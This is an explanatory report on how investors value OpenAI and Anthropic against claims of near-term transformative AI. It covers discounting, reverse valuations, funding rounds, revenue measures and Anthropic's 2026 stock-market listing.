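# How financial markets price claims of near-term transformative AI and the automation of knowledge work

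## How a share price reflects claims about the distant future

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that causes large and lasting changes in living standards or economic growth. Several companies expect to build it within years, and expect it to do much of the work that people now do at desks. Investors have to judge these claims before anyone knows whether they are true. They trade stakes in AI labs such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), which develop the most capable general-purpose models. They also trade shares in the chipmakers and data-centre owners that supply the labs, and in the software firms and employers whose business AI may change. The prices of these investments depend on profits expected years ahead, so they can offer evidence of what investors expect from AI. Interpreting that evidence takes some basic finance, because a share can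 also rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with anyone's view of the technology.

### What the companies claim, and what outsiders expect

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a livestream that the company aimed to have a research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, that it had met the first goal. By "intern" it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also reported that people still set the research priorities, and that over the previous six months more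 than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention.

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that its "total addressable market" exceeds $30 trillion a year, roughly the annual output of the United States. This is the revenue a company would earn if it captured the whole market it could serve. Dina (2026), in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*, compared this figure with the $2.4 trillion in revenue that 191 listed American technology companies earned the year before. Anthropic's figure is larger because it includes the human labour that AI might replace, whereas a software company would count software budgets. It measures the size of a market, not expected sales. The venture investor Alex Brunicki told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe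 its ‘total addressable market’*, that professionals would treat it as a kind of mission statement and build their own cash-flow models from contracts, products and nearer-term revenue targets.

Outside forecasters give later dates. Between April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests, when artificial general intelligence would exist. Its demanding definition required a commercial system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance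 by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% and 25% gives an overall chance of roughly one in five by 2039.

OpenAI's date of 2028 and the panel's date of 2050 could both be right, since a machine that does AI research could arrive long before one that does every desk job well. But a $30 trillion market needs something close to the second machine. It also needs that machine to be cheap, because a system that costs five times as much as a worker would meet the panel's definition but replace few people. The panel has also predicted slow progress on nearer questions. Its median expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled human 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

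FutureSearch, a forecasting company, noted that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two prominent AI forecasters, moved their predicted dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved its estimates slightly earlier still. One of its milestones, the "Automated Coder", is much narrower than the panel's. It is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

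### What a dollar in ten years is worth today

Someone who invests $39 at 10% a year has about $100 after ten years. A promise of $100 in ten years is therefore worth about $39 now, which is its present value. The yearly rate used in this calculation is the discount rate, which compensates the investor for waiting and for the risk of not being paid. An investor might demand 15% for a riskier promise, which would make the same $100 worth only about $25 now. In general, an amount C due in t years has a present value of C / (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate.

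The present value of a payment depends heavily on when it arrives. At a 10% discount rate, $100 arriving two years from now, in 2028, is worth about $83 today, while $100 arriving in 2050 is worth about $10. Two investors who agree on how much AI will eventually earn can therefore differ eightfold on what to pay for it if one expects the earnings in 2028 and the other in 2050.

To value a company, an analyst applies the formula to its free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs, taxes and investment. Investment is especially important in AI, where a lab or cloud company may report fast-growing sales and still spend more on chips and buildings than it takes in. The analyst forecasts free cash flow for each year, usually for five or ten years, and discounts each year's figure. A single sum, the terminal value, represents the cash flow from all later years. If cash flow grows at a steady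 rate g after the forecast period, the terminal value equals the first year's cash flow after that period divided by (r − g), where r is the discount rate. The analyst then discounts the terminal value to the present.

Two hypothetical companies will each produce $1 of free cash flow next year. The first company's cash flow grows by 2% a year forever. The second's grows by 40% a year until year ten and by 2% a year after that.

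| | Value at 15% | Part from after year ten | Value at 10% | Part from after year ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady company | $7.70 | 30% | $12.50 | 47% |
| Fast-growing company | $64.70 | 62% | $135.40 | 75% |

The fast-growing company is worth far more, and most of its value comes from years that no one has forecast in detail. The same is largely true of real labs. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, modelled OpenAI and Anthropic at the prices investors paid in spring 2026, with cash flow that starts out negative, and found that about three quarters of the value came from after year ten.

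The table also shows how much the discount rate matters. Raising it from 10% to 15% cuts the fast-growing company's value by more than half, even if expectations about AI stay the same. A rise from 10% to 11% cuts that company's value by about 16% and the steady company's by about 11%. So when AI shares (the shares of labs, chipmakers, data-centre owners and large cloud companies) fall together, higher interest rates or a general loss of appetite for risk can be the whole cause. Growth expectations and the discount rate may also have opposing effects on share prices, because the expectation of very fast growth can itself raise interest rates.

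### Who ends up with the gains

An investor who is certain that transformative AI will arrive in 2030 still cannot conclude from this that any particular share is cheap, because the gains may not reach that company's shareholders.

If an employer pays $100 in wages for work that a model can do with $5 of computing, a lab that alone has such a model can charge nearly $100. If four labs have one, each can win customers by undercutting the others, and the price falls towards $5. The employer keeps the savings until its own competitors also use the models and cut their prices, which passes the gain to customers. AI does the same work in both cases, but with competition the labs earn little more than $5 in revenue from work that cost $100 in wages. In Nolan's article, Brunicki raised a related worry that Anthropic's customers may turn to specialised models built on cheaper open-source systems.

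The inventor of a technology does not necessarily profit most from it. Peterson draws here on the economist David Teece, who argued in 1986 that profits may go to whoever controls the other assets needed to bring an invention to market, such as factories or distribution networks. If a lab's model helps to find a successful drug, the lab might earn only its ordinary usage fees, or it might also have negotiated milestone payments, royalties or an ownership stake. These terms affect the value of the lab's shares, even though the drug is equally valuable to patients under any of them.

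Beliefs about AI affect different companies' share prices in different ways. The labs gain most if they stay ahead and keep the power to set prices. Their suppliers earn money earlier, whether or not the labs ever make a profit. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reported revenue of $81.6 billion for the first quarter of its fiscal year 2027, of which $75.2 billion came from data centres. Its share price still depends on continued orders, which someone must eventually pay for out of profits.

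Companies that sell what AI might replace, such as some software and outsourcing firms, could lose out even if AI makes the economy much richer. Employers with large wage bills for desk work could gain for as long as competition lets them keep the savings. One company can belong to both groups: a software firm may need fewer programmers but also sell less. In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen (2026) analyse AI as a stack of layers, from semiconductors up to applications, and argue that one layer can be overpriced while cash flows justify the price of another. Assessing each layer separately seems a better starting point than asking whether investors as a whole believe in AI.

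### Revenue figures, forecasts and surprises

Investors cannot observe a company's distant earnings, so they look for clues in its near-term results, and the figure that labs most often publish is run-rate revenue. This is usually the most recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve (Willison, 2026). For a fast-growing company, it is far higher than the revenue of any year so far. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, above $30 billion in early April 2026, above $47 billion in May and above $65 billion at the end of July. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* reported actual second-quarter revenue of a little over $11.5 billion, or about $46 billion if multiplied by four.

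A run rate also assumes that revenue will continue at the latest month's pace, which may prove too low or too high. Three months at the July pace would have brought Anthropic about $16.3 billion. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so growth after July must have been slow by the company's earlier standards. Comparisons between labs are even less reliable. Peterson notes that the published rates are not audited annual revenue, and that labs reportedly differ in whether they count sales through cloud companies in full or only their own share.

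Listed companies often also publish guidance, which is their own forecast for the next quarter or year. Guidance can move a share price more than the results published with it, because the results describe a quarter that is already over. Both move the price by differing from what investors expected, since the price already reflects those expectations. If a company's sales grow by 50% when investors expected 60%, its shares will usually fall. For example, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was up about 45% in three months, yet Mowshowitz estimated from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, that the news lowered the company's value by about 4%. He thought the drop would have been larger if people hadn't already known that Anthropic's models had gone through a weak period.

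Economists measure how share prices react to news with an event study. The researcher picks the dates on which news arrived, estimates how the share would have moved without it, usually from how the share tends to move with the whole market, and subtracts that estimate from the actual move. If a share normally moves in step with the market but falls by 5% on a day when the market rises by 1%, the unexplained move is minus 6 percentage points. The researcher then checks whether that is large compared with the share's moves on ordinary days.

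Event studies have well-known weaknesses. Other news on the same day may also move the price. If investors learned of the event beforehand, the price will have moved earlier and the study will show no effect. A researcher who picks the dates after looking at the price chart will find an effect almost every time. Even a clean event study measures only the change in price, so it cannot show how strongly investors believed the claim beforehand.

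### Why a price is not a poll

There are several reasons not to treat the price of AI shares as investors' average opinion of AI.

The same share price can reflect many different beliefs. Investors might pay $100 for a share because they are sure it will be worth about that much, or because they see a 10% chance that it will be worth $1,000 and a 90% chance that it will be worth nothing. Investors with the second view may pay a high price even if they think transformative AI will probably not arrive.

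Prices also depend on how much people want money in each possible outcome. Homeowners knowingly pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back, because it pays out when they need it. As Wang and Chen put it in standard finance terms, prices contain risk-adjusted probabilities, which differ from the plain odds. The price of AI shares will understate the odds that investors give to an AI boom if the shares pay off mainly when investors are already doing well, and overstate them if the shares pay off while those same investors are losing their jobs.

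A share price can also reflect only the views of the most optimistic investors. Suppose three investors think a share is worth $150 and seven think it is worth $50. The seven could push the price down by short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. Where short selling is costly or impossible, the three optimists can set the price by themselves if they have enough money. Wang and Chen trace this argument to work from the 1970s. It applies especially to labs that are still private, because sceptics can hardly short their shares at all.

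Investors in a private funding round often buy preferred shares, which can carry protections that ordinary shares lack, so multiplying their price by the total number of shares can overstate what the company is worth. Some of these investors also sell computing services to the lab, as Peterson points out, and may profit from those sales as well as from their stake. Other investors, in both private and public markets, may have no opinion about AI in 2035 and buy only because they expect to sell to somebody more enthusiastic next year.

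The hardest problem is that nobody observes the discount rate. The economist Eugene Fama has long argued that any test of whether a market has priced something correctly also tests the researcher's assumptions about the returns investors require. Inferring investors' beliefs from a price depends on the same assumptions. When Peterson solved for the revenue that would justify OpenAI's price, lowering the assumed discount rate from 15% to 10% cut the required revenue by more than half.

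## What OpenAI and Anthropic would have to earn to justify their valuations

A reverse valuation starts from a company's price and solves for the future revenue that would justify it. Peterson, of the University of Poitiers, applied the method to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 and estimated that each would need annual revenue of about $350 billion to $1.5 trillion within ten years, depending on financial assumptions that nobody can check today. The low end is close to Nvidia's annualized revenue of about $326 billion in early 2026. No company has come near the high end. An investor could therefore have paid these prices while expecting either a very large software business or something much closer to transformative AI.

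### The funding rounds

OpenAI (2026) announced on 31 March that investors had committed $122 billion at a "post-money" valuation of $852 billion, which includes the new investment, and that its revenue was $2 billion a month. In May, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, with run-rate revenue above $47 billion. Peterson starts from these valuations and revenue figures. The table compares them with other recent rounds.

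| Round | Valuation | Yearly sales pace | Valuation divided by sales pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $183 billion | above $5 billion | below 37 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $852 billion | $24 billion | 36 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $965 billion | above $47 billion | below 21 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | $1,250 billion | $50 billion | 25 |

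Anthropic's valuation rose about fivefold between September 2025 and May 2026, while its sales pace rose about ninefold. Investors in the later round thus paid less for each dollar of current sales, as one would expect if they thought growth would slow. The higher valuation is therefore weak evidence that investors had become more confident about transformative AI.

OpenAI's latest round shows how quickly a private valuation can move. At the end of September, the company sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion before the new money, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). Two investors quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) put the original target at $1.5 trillion. The first $11 billion arrived in November at $1.25 trillion, after a month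 of cooling sentiment towards AI companies. In Peterson's main setting, the $250 billion drop from $1.5 trillion to $1.25 trillion corresponds to roughly $400 billion of yearly revenue in year ten.

Even OpenAI's current annualised revenue is uncertain. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*, reports nearly $70 billion. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, cites a Financial Times figure of $50 billion at the end of the third quarter, described as net. A valuation of $1.25 trillion is about 18 times the first figure and 25 times the second.

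### The equation

Peterson discounts ten years of free cash flow, adds a terminal value, and sets the total equal to the price:

λP = Σ Rₜmₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ + q × R₁₀m₁₀(1 + g) / ((r − g)(1 + r)¹⁰)

The sum runs from year one to year ten. The symbols have these meanings:

- P is the valuation from the funding round, and λ (lambda) is the fraction of it that represents the value of the lab's operations. Peterson normally sets λ to 1.
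- Rₜ is revenue in year t. It grows by the same percentage every year, from today's sales pace R₀ to the unknown R₁₀, so Rₜ = R₀ × (R₁₀ / R₀)^(t/10).
- mₜ is the cash margin, the share of revenue that remains as free cash flow. It changes in equal yearly steps, so mₜ = m₀ + (m₁₀ − m₀) × t/10.
- r is the discount rate, and g is the yearly growth of cash flow after year ten.
- q is the fraction of the terminal value that counts, normally 1.

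The equation is solved by trying values of R₁₀ until the two sides match. In the main setting, the discount rate is 15%, later growth is 2%, and the cash margin rises from −10% to 25%. OpenAI's revenue then has to grow 49% a year for a decade, to $1.32 trillion, and Anthropic's has to grow 41% a year, to $1.47 trillion. Free cash flow in year ten would be about $330 billion for OpenAI and $367 billion for Anthropic.

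With a discount rate of 10% and a final margin of 40%, the same prices require only $347 billion and $386 billion, or growth of 31% and 23% a year.

### Which assumptions matter most

Peterson also changed the assumptions separately. Each row below gives the revenue needed in year ten.

| Setting | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main setting (15% discount rate, 25% margin) | $1,321 billion | $1,469 billion |
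| Discount rate of 10% | $571 billion | $638 billion |
| Final margin of 40% | $797 billion | $879 billion |
| Both changes together | $347 billion | $386 billion |
| No positive cash flow until year seven | $1,440 billion | $1,634 billion |
| Only half the terminal value counts | $2,168 billion | $2,389 billion |

The discount rate has a larger effect than the margin. The gap between 10% and 15% can be read as a chance of failure. An investor who wants 10% a year and sees a 4.3% chance each year that the lab's cash flow disappears for good should discount the successful path at 15%. Over ten years, that yearly risk compounds to a 36% chance of failure. An investor who thinks OpenAI is about as safe as an established technology company can therefore justify the price with far less revenue than a more worried investor needs.

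Margins are a little easier to judge, because older companies offer a comparison. Peterson calculates that the software company ServiceNow turned 34.5% of its 2025 revenue into cash after buying property and equipment, while the consulting firm Accenture turned 15.6% into cash. These figures are only a rough guide, since they leave out costs such as pay in shares. But to reach a 40% margin, a lab would have to beat a successful software company while paying for chips, data centres and the training of each new model.

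The terminal value supplies about three quarters of the total, and counting only half of it raises the required revenue by about 63%. Doubling today's sales lowers the required revenue by only 2–3%, because the extra sales come mostly in early years, when the margin is negative or thin. News that a lab's revenue has doubled can still matter a great deal to investors, mainly because it changes their forecast of later growth.

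In Peterson's growth path, OpenAI's revenue grows by 49% in year ten and by only 2% in year eleven. This abrupt slowdown makes the year-ten figures look more demanding, and a real company would probably slow down gradually. If revenue instead grew by 20% a year for five more years before slowing to 2%, OpenAI's required year-ten revenue would fall from $1.32 trillion to about $760 billion, though revenue would still have to reach about $1.9 trillion in year fifteen. The $760 billion and $1.9 trillion figures are new calculations that extend Peterson's equation, not results from the paper.

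### A price of $1.5 trillion

By November, some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion for its planned share sale, according to Reuters. The next table shows what that valuation requires if revenue starts at $47 billion. These figures are also new calculations using Peterson's equation.

| Discount rate and final margin | Revenue in year ten | Yearly growth | Part of value from after year ten |
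|---|---|---|---|
| 15% and 25% | $2.32 trillion | 48% | 75% |
| 10% and 25% | $1.00 trillion | 36% | 82% |
| 10% and 40% | $0.61 trillion | 29% | 80% |

In the first case, Anthropic would earn almost as much as 191 listed American technology companies together recently did, or about 8% of the $30 trillion market it reportedly describes to investors. In the last case, it would need about 2% of that market. Anthropic could earn even $2.3 trillion without capturing most of the world's pay for desk work, but its customers would have to spend more than any software company's customers ever have.

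Anthropic reportedly forecasts revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, well ahead of these paths. Revenue growing at 48% a year would reach about $103 billion after two years. This early lead would add little value if growth then stalled, for the same reason that doubling today's sales makes so little difference.

### OpenAI's projected losses

OpenAI expects to lose far more cash in the next few years than Peterson's main setting assumes. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030* summarises a company presentation that the Financial Times obtained in September. OpenAI forecast that its annual revenue would rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, for a five-year total of $840 billion. It expected to spend about $856 billion on computing power and infrastructure by the end of 2030, which is more than all its revenue. It expected total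 free cash flow of minus $278 billion.

In Peterson's main setting, OpenAI has a small positive cash flow of $14.6 billion over the first five years. If it instead loses $278 billion, spread evenly over those years, the revenue it needs in year ten rises from $1.32 trillion to $1.63 trillion. In the more generous setting, the required revenue rises from $347 billion to $443 billion.

OpenAI's forecast for 2030 is above the $347 billion that the generous setting originally required in year ten. If the forecast comes true, the doubtful part of the valuation will be the margin. OpenAI would have to go from spending more than it earns to keeping 40 cents of every dollar, while competitors try to take its customers. It would also need outside money in the meantime. The Financial Times reported that it was on track to use up the cash from its March round by 2028. Deutscher cites a July report that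 OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data-centre commitments, which could make it hard to cut spending if sales disappoint.

### Can the labs earn this by selling access?

Today the labs mostly sell access to their models. Individuals and companies pay either a monthly subscription or a fee based on how much text the models process, measured in word fragments called tokens.

Subscriptions at today's prices would supply only a small part of the required revenue. Peterson imagines a lab with 200 million consumer subscribers and 100 million business users, about four and eleven times what OpenAI reported in February 2026 (more than 50 million and 9 million). These customers would bring in $52.8 billion a year. OpenAI would still need about $295 billion from metered use in the generous setting and $1.27 trillion in the main one. Sales on that scale seem to depend on businesses using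 AI agents to automate large amounts of knowledge work and paying for the computing each task uses.

Some evidence suggests that usage can grow quickly. Among firms that already had ChatGPT's main business subscription in June 2025, the amount of text the models produced rose about fourfold by March 2026. Peterson estimates that OpenAI's planned data centres could support about $100 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2028, if they open on time and each unit of capacity earns as much as it did in 2025.

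But revenue can grow much more slowly than usage. On the cloud platform Vercel, the volume of tokens from OpenAI's models nearly doubled between June and July 2026, while their value at published prices rose only about 15%. *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿* (鲍, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also cut prices sharply to win business customers from Anthropic and from cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) is more optimistic about customer loyalty, arguing that open-weight models can narrow the gap in test scores without replacing the integration and support that keep large customers. It also warns that Anthropic's dependence on coding customers is a risk if that market levels off.

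Peterson compares the two labs' combined requirement with what the world might spend on AI software and services in 2036. If that total were $5 trillion, OpenAI and Anthropic would need 56% of it in the main setting and 15% in the generous one. If it were $2 trillion, they would need 140% of it in the main setting, which is impossible. The research firm Gartner forecast about $1 trillion for 2026, although its figure may count some sales between businesses twice. Access sales could plausibly meet the lower requirement, but to meet the higher one, the market would have to grow to several times today's size and the two companies would have to take more than half of it despite competition from Google and the open-weight developers.

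### Other ways to earn money

The labs have begun to seek income based on the value of the work as well as the computing used. In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, proposed licences, intellectual property agreements and payment by results for scientific uses. Such deals could give a lab a share in a discovery worth billions, even if the model used only a few thousand dollars of computing.

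The public record shows more proposals for earning income than actual income. Ginkgo Bioworks used OpenAI's GPT-5 to design experiments in its automated laboratory and reported a 40% cut in the cost of producing a protein. Ginkgo now sells a product based on this work, but neither company has disclosed whether OpenAI receives a share. Anthropic has bought a biotechnology start-up, Coefficient Bio, but Peterson found no drug candidate or royalty connected with it. OpenAI's advertising pilot reached annualised revenue of more than $100 million in under six weeks, about 0.03% of even the lower requirement.

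Both labs have also started helping businesses install and use AI. OpenAI owns a stake in Thrive Holdings, which runs accounting and IT firms, and controls a separate company that redesigns customers' work around OpenAI's models. The news site Axios reported that outside investors in the second company would receive a minimum return of 17.5%, which would leave less for OpenAI than its ownership stake suggests.

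Services would have to become far larger or more profitable to change the valuation much. Accenture produced $10.9 billion of cash in its 2025 fiscal year, about 3% of what either lab needs in Peterson's main setting. Services also tend to have lower margins. If the labs' final margin were 15%, roughly Accenture's level, their combined required revenue would rise from $2.79 trillion to $4.85 trillion. A lab that does the customer's work itself can charge more, but the extra revenue has to cover the extra cost.

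Application companies may also keep the gains for themselves. The robot maker Figure stopped working with OpenAI and built its own models because it needed AI designed for its robots. Investors may hope for large royalties from medicine or robotics, but nothing disclosed so far shows that they are paying for a specific income stream.

### Why the headline price may be too high

The calculations so far treat the full funding-round valuation as the value of the business. But preferred shares can push that valuation above what the business is worth, and a simple example shows by how much.

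Suppose a company has 100 shares, including ten preferred shares that investors have just bought for $100 each. Preferred shareholders have the right to recover their $100 a share before ordinary shareholders receive anything. The company has an even chance of ending up worth $14,000 or $600. If it is worth $14,000, every share is worth $140. If it is worth $600, the preferred shareholders take all of it, or $60 a share, and ordinary shareholders get nothing. A preferred share is worth $100 on average, but an ordinary share is worth only $70. Multiplying $100 by 100 shares gives a headline valuation of $10,000, although the company is worth only $7,300 on average.

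SoftBank's $30 billion investment in OpenAI was in preferred shares, but the public documents Peterson cites don't give the full terms for all investors. Peterson tests the possible effect by setting λ to 0.75, which lowers the required revenue by about a quarter, to $982 billion for OpenAI and $1.09 trillion for Anthropic. The true adjustment could be smaller, because preferred shares usually convert into ordinary shares when a company lists on the stock market, so their protection is worth less if investors expect a successful listing soon.

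Investors that also supply the labs may have their own reasons to pay more. A supplier might sensibly pay $100 for shares it thinks are worth $90 if the investment leads to orders that bring it an extra $20 of profit. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI's March round and Nvidia $30 billion, together about two thirds of the total. It also reports that $35 billion of Amazon's money depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone.

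Anthropic's May round included $15 billion from large cloud companies and money from the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix. But four investment firms, Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia, led the round. Supplier relationships may have raised the price, but they are unlikely to explain most of it.

### Revenue multiples and two opposing valuations

Many investors use a shorter method, multiplying a revenue forecast for a year or two ahead by a number that seems reasonable for a fast-growing company. ION Analytics calculated that a $2 trillion price for Anthropic would be about 30 times its July run rate of $65 billion, but only 10 times its forecast revenue for 2028. According to a Reuters report carried by the stock-exchange operator Euronext, investors accept a valuation based on 2028 revenue largely because Anthropic has already grown so fast.

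The lower multiple makes the price look more modest but leaves the hardest assumptions unstated. In Peterson's equation, the cash flow after year ten is worth about two times year-ten revenue in the main setting and about five times in the generous one. An investor who pays ten times 2028 revenue is therefore assuming several more years of rapid growth after that. The investor also needs a return while waiting. At 15% a year, a company bought for $2 trillion has to be worth about $2.6 trillion two years later, or 13 times the forecast revenue.

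In *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (2026), New York University finance professor Aswath Damodaran similarly argues that investors would "price" OpenAI and Anthropic with measures such as run rates instead of valuing their future cash flows. His own cash-flow valuation still puts Anthropic at $1.48 trillion, with revenue close to $1 trillion by 2036 and an operating margin of about 27%, according to *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. His estimates of 2036 revenue range from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best.

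The central estimate is close to the middle row of the table for a $1.5 trillion price, where a 10% discount rate and a 25% margin require revenue of $1 trillion. An operating margin is measured before tax, so Damodaran must be more generous than Peterson on something else, such as the discount rate or later growth. Still, the comparison suggests that revenue below Peterson's $2.3 trillion can justify these prices if investors accept a return of around 10%.

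The research firm New Constructs reached the opposite conclusion. According to *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026), it said that Anthropic might be worth $144 billion and that a $2 trillion price would require profits twice as large as Nvidia's by 2035. *Unprecedented Test Of Investor Gullibility* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports the same gap as an overvaluation of up to 93%. In Peterson's main setting, a value of $144 billion corresponds to revenue of about $200 billion in year ten. That matches the revenue in Damodaran's worst case, and Anthropic reportedly expects to reach about that much by 2028. A low valuation could therefore be right even if AI succeeds as a technology, because growth could slow sharply after the next two years or competition could keep margins low.

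In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026), Ludovic Phalippou, who has written a book on valuing private companies, doubts that either side can know enough to value the company this way. He points out that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics, and suspects that nobody producing trillion-dollar valuations knows what the industry will look like in five years. Peterson's results support his point about inputs, since plausible changes to two of them cut the required revenue by about three quarters. But the equation still helps to show what investors disagree about. Two people who both expect Anthropic to earn $600 billion a year by the mid-2030s can still disagree about whether $1.5 trillion is a fair price or several times too high.

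## Anthropic's prospectus and its first weeks on the stock market

Before October 2026, anyone valuing Anthropic had to rely on leaks and the company's own announcements of its run-rate revenue. Its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the general public, required it to file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the US financial regulator. The statement included a prospectus that set out the company's accounts, business plan and risks, so investors could check a leading AI lab's finances in detail. From 19 November they could also trade its shares on the Nasdaq exchange.

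### From the filing to the first trades

Anthropic filed confidentially in June and made the documents public on 26 October, without giving a price or number of shares. Press reports at the time put the target valuation between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that some investors expected as much as $2.4 trillion once trading began.

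On 10 November, Anthropic proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share, which valued it at up to $1.4 trillion. Its run-rate revenue had risen 14%, from about $71 billion in late September to $81 billion at the end of October, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*. Yet the top of the valuation range was 30% below the $2 trillion in some earlier reports. Nolan links the lower valuation to a sell-off in AI shares after the US midterm elections and to turmoil at Nvidia.

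Demand was stronger than the price range implied. Underwriters, the banks that run an IPO, collect orders from investors and agree a price with the company. On 18 November the two sides agreed on $83 a share, and Anthropic raised the number of shares on offer from 825 million to 980 million. The underwriters also used an option to buy 147 million more. Anthropic (2026) reported that the sale raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. All seven are chip or cloud companies that may also sell to Anthropic.

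| Date | Share price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | $83 | Offer price |
| 19 November | $111.50 | First trade |
| 19 November | about $97 | First close, 17% above the offer price |
| 24 November | $82.78 | First fall below the offer price |
| 3 December | $123.18 | Record high |
| 8 December | about $117 | 20% above the first close |

Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the offer price. Selling them at the first day's closing price would have raised about $15.6 billion more for the company. But five days after the debut, the offer price looked about right, according to Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026). EconoTimes reported a record intraday high for the shares in *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

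Elon Musk's rocket and AI company SpaceX had set the previous record in June, raising $85.7 billion at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Its shares fell below their offer price about a month later.

### Why reports give different market values

At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion on a "fully diluted" count, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). A basic count includes only existing shares, while a fully diluted count also includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive. Both $1.5 trillion at $83 a share and $1.4 trillion at $78 a share imply about 18 billion shares.

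ABC News' *Anthropic seeks $70 to $78 a share in new IPO filing* (2026) reported the $1.3 trillion figure on 10 November, before the final price was known. Eighteen billion shares at $74, the middle of the range, are worth $1.33 trillion. Most of the gap between $1.3 trillion and $1.5 trillion therefore comes from the difference between the proposed price and the final one.

During the first day of trading, Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed a market value of $1.27 trillion and a share price of $96, which implies about 13 billion shares. The same page listed 7.58 billion shares outstanding, which would make the company worth about $730 billion at that price.

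Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Has Jumped 20% Since Its First Close in November*, put the company's market value near $905 billion on 8 December. That figure implies about 7.8 billion shares, which probably leaves out much of the company's stock. The share price had risen 40% since the IPO, but comparing Moadel's figure with the $1.5 trillion valuation at the IPO would wrongly suggest a 40% loss. With 18 billion shares, the count used in all the calculations below, Anthropic was worth about $2.1 trillion.

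### Revenue, operating result and cash

Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times the figure a year earlier. Its operating costs exceeded its revenue by $693 million. An amended filing on 2 November added third-quarter results, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) sets out in detail.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
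|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to two items. It spent $5.0 billion on computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs considerably more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. It also recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion for the quarter.

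The near-zero operating result combines profit from serving customers with very high spending on research. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in the first half on computing to serve its customers. The company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. It could become very profitable for a while by cutting research, but it would then have to compete with better models from other labs. An investor who expects a cash margin of 25% or 40% within ten years is assuming that Anthropic will spend a much smaller share of its revenue on research without losing its customers.

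Operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half, compared with an outflow of $1.5 billion a year earlier. This figure is better than the operating loss because some expenses, such as pay in shares, use no cash. It doesn't subtract investment, as free cash flow would.

### How a rising valuation created a loss

Anthropic's net loss for the same six months was $80.7 billion, one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. About $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes, which are loans the lender can exchange for shares.

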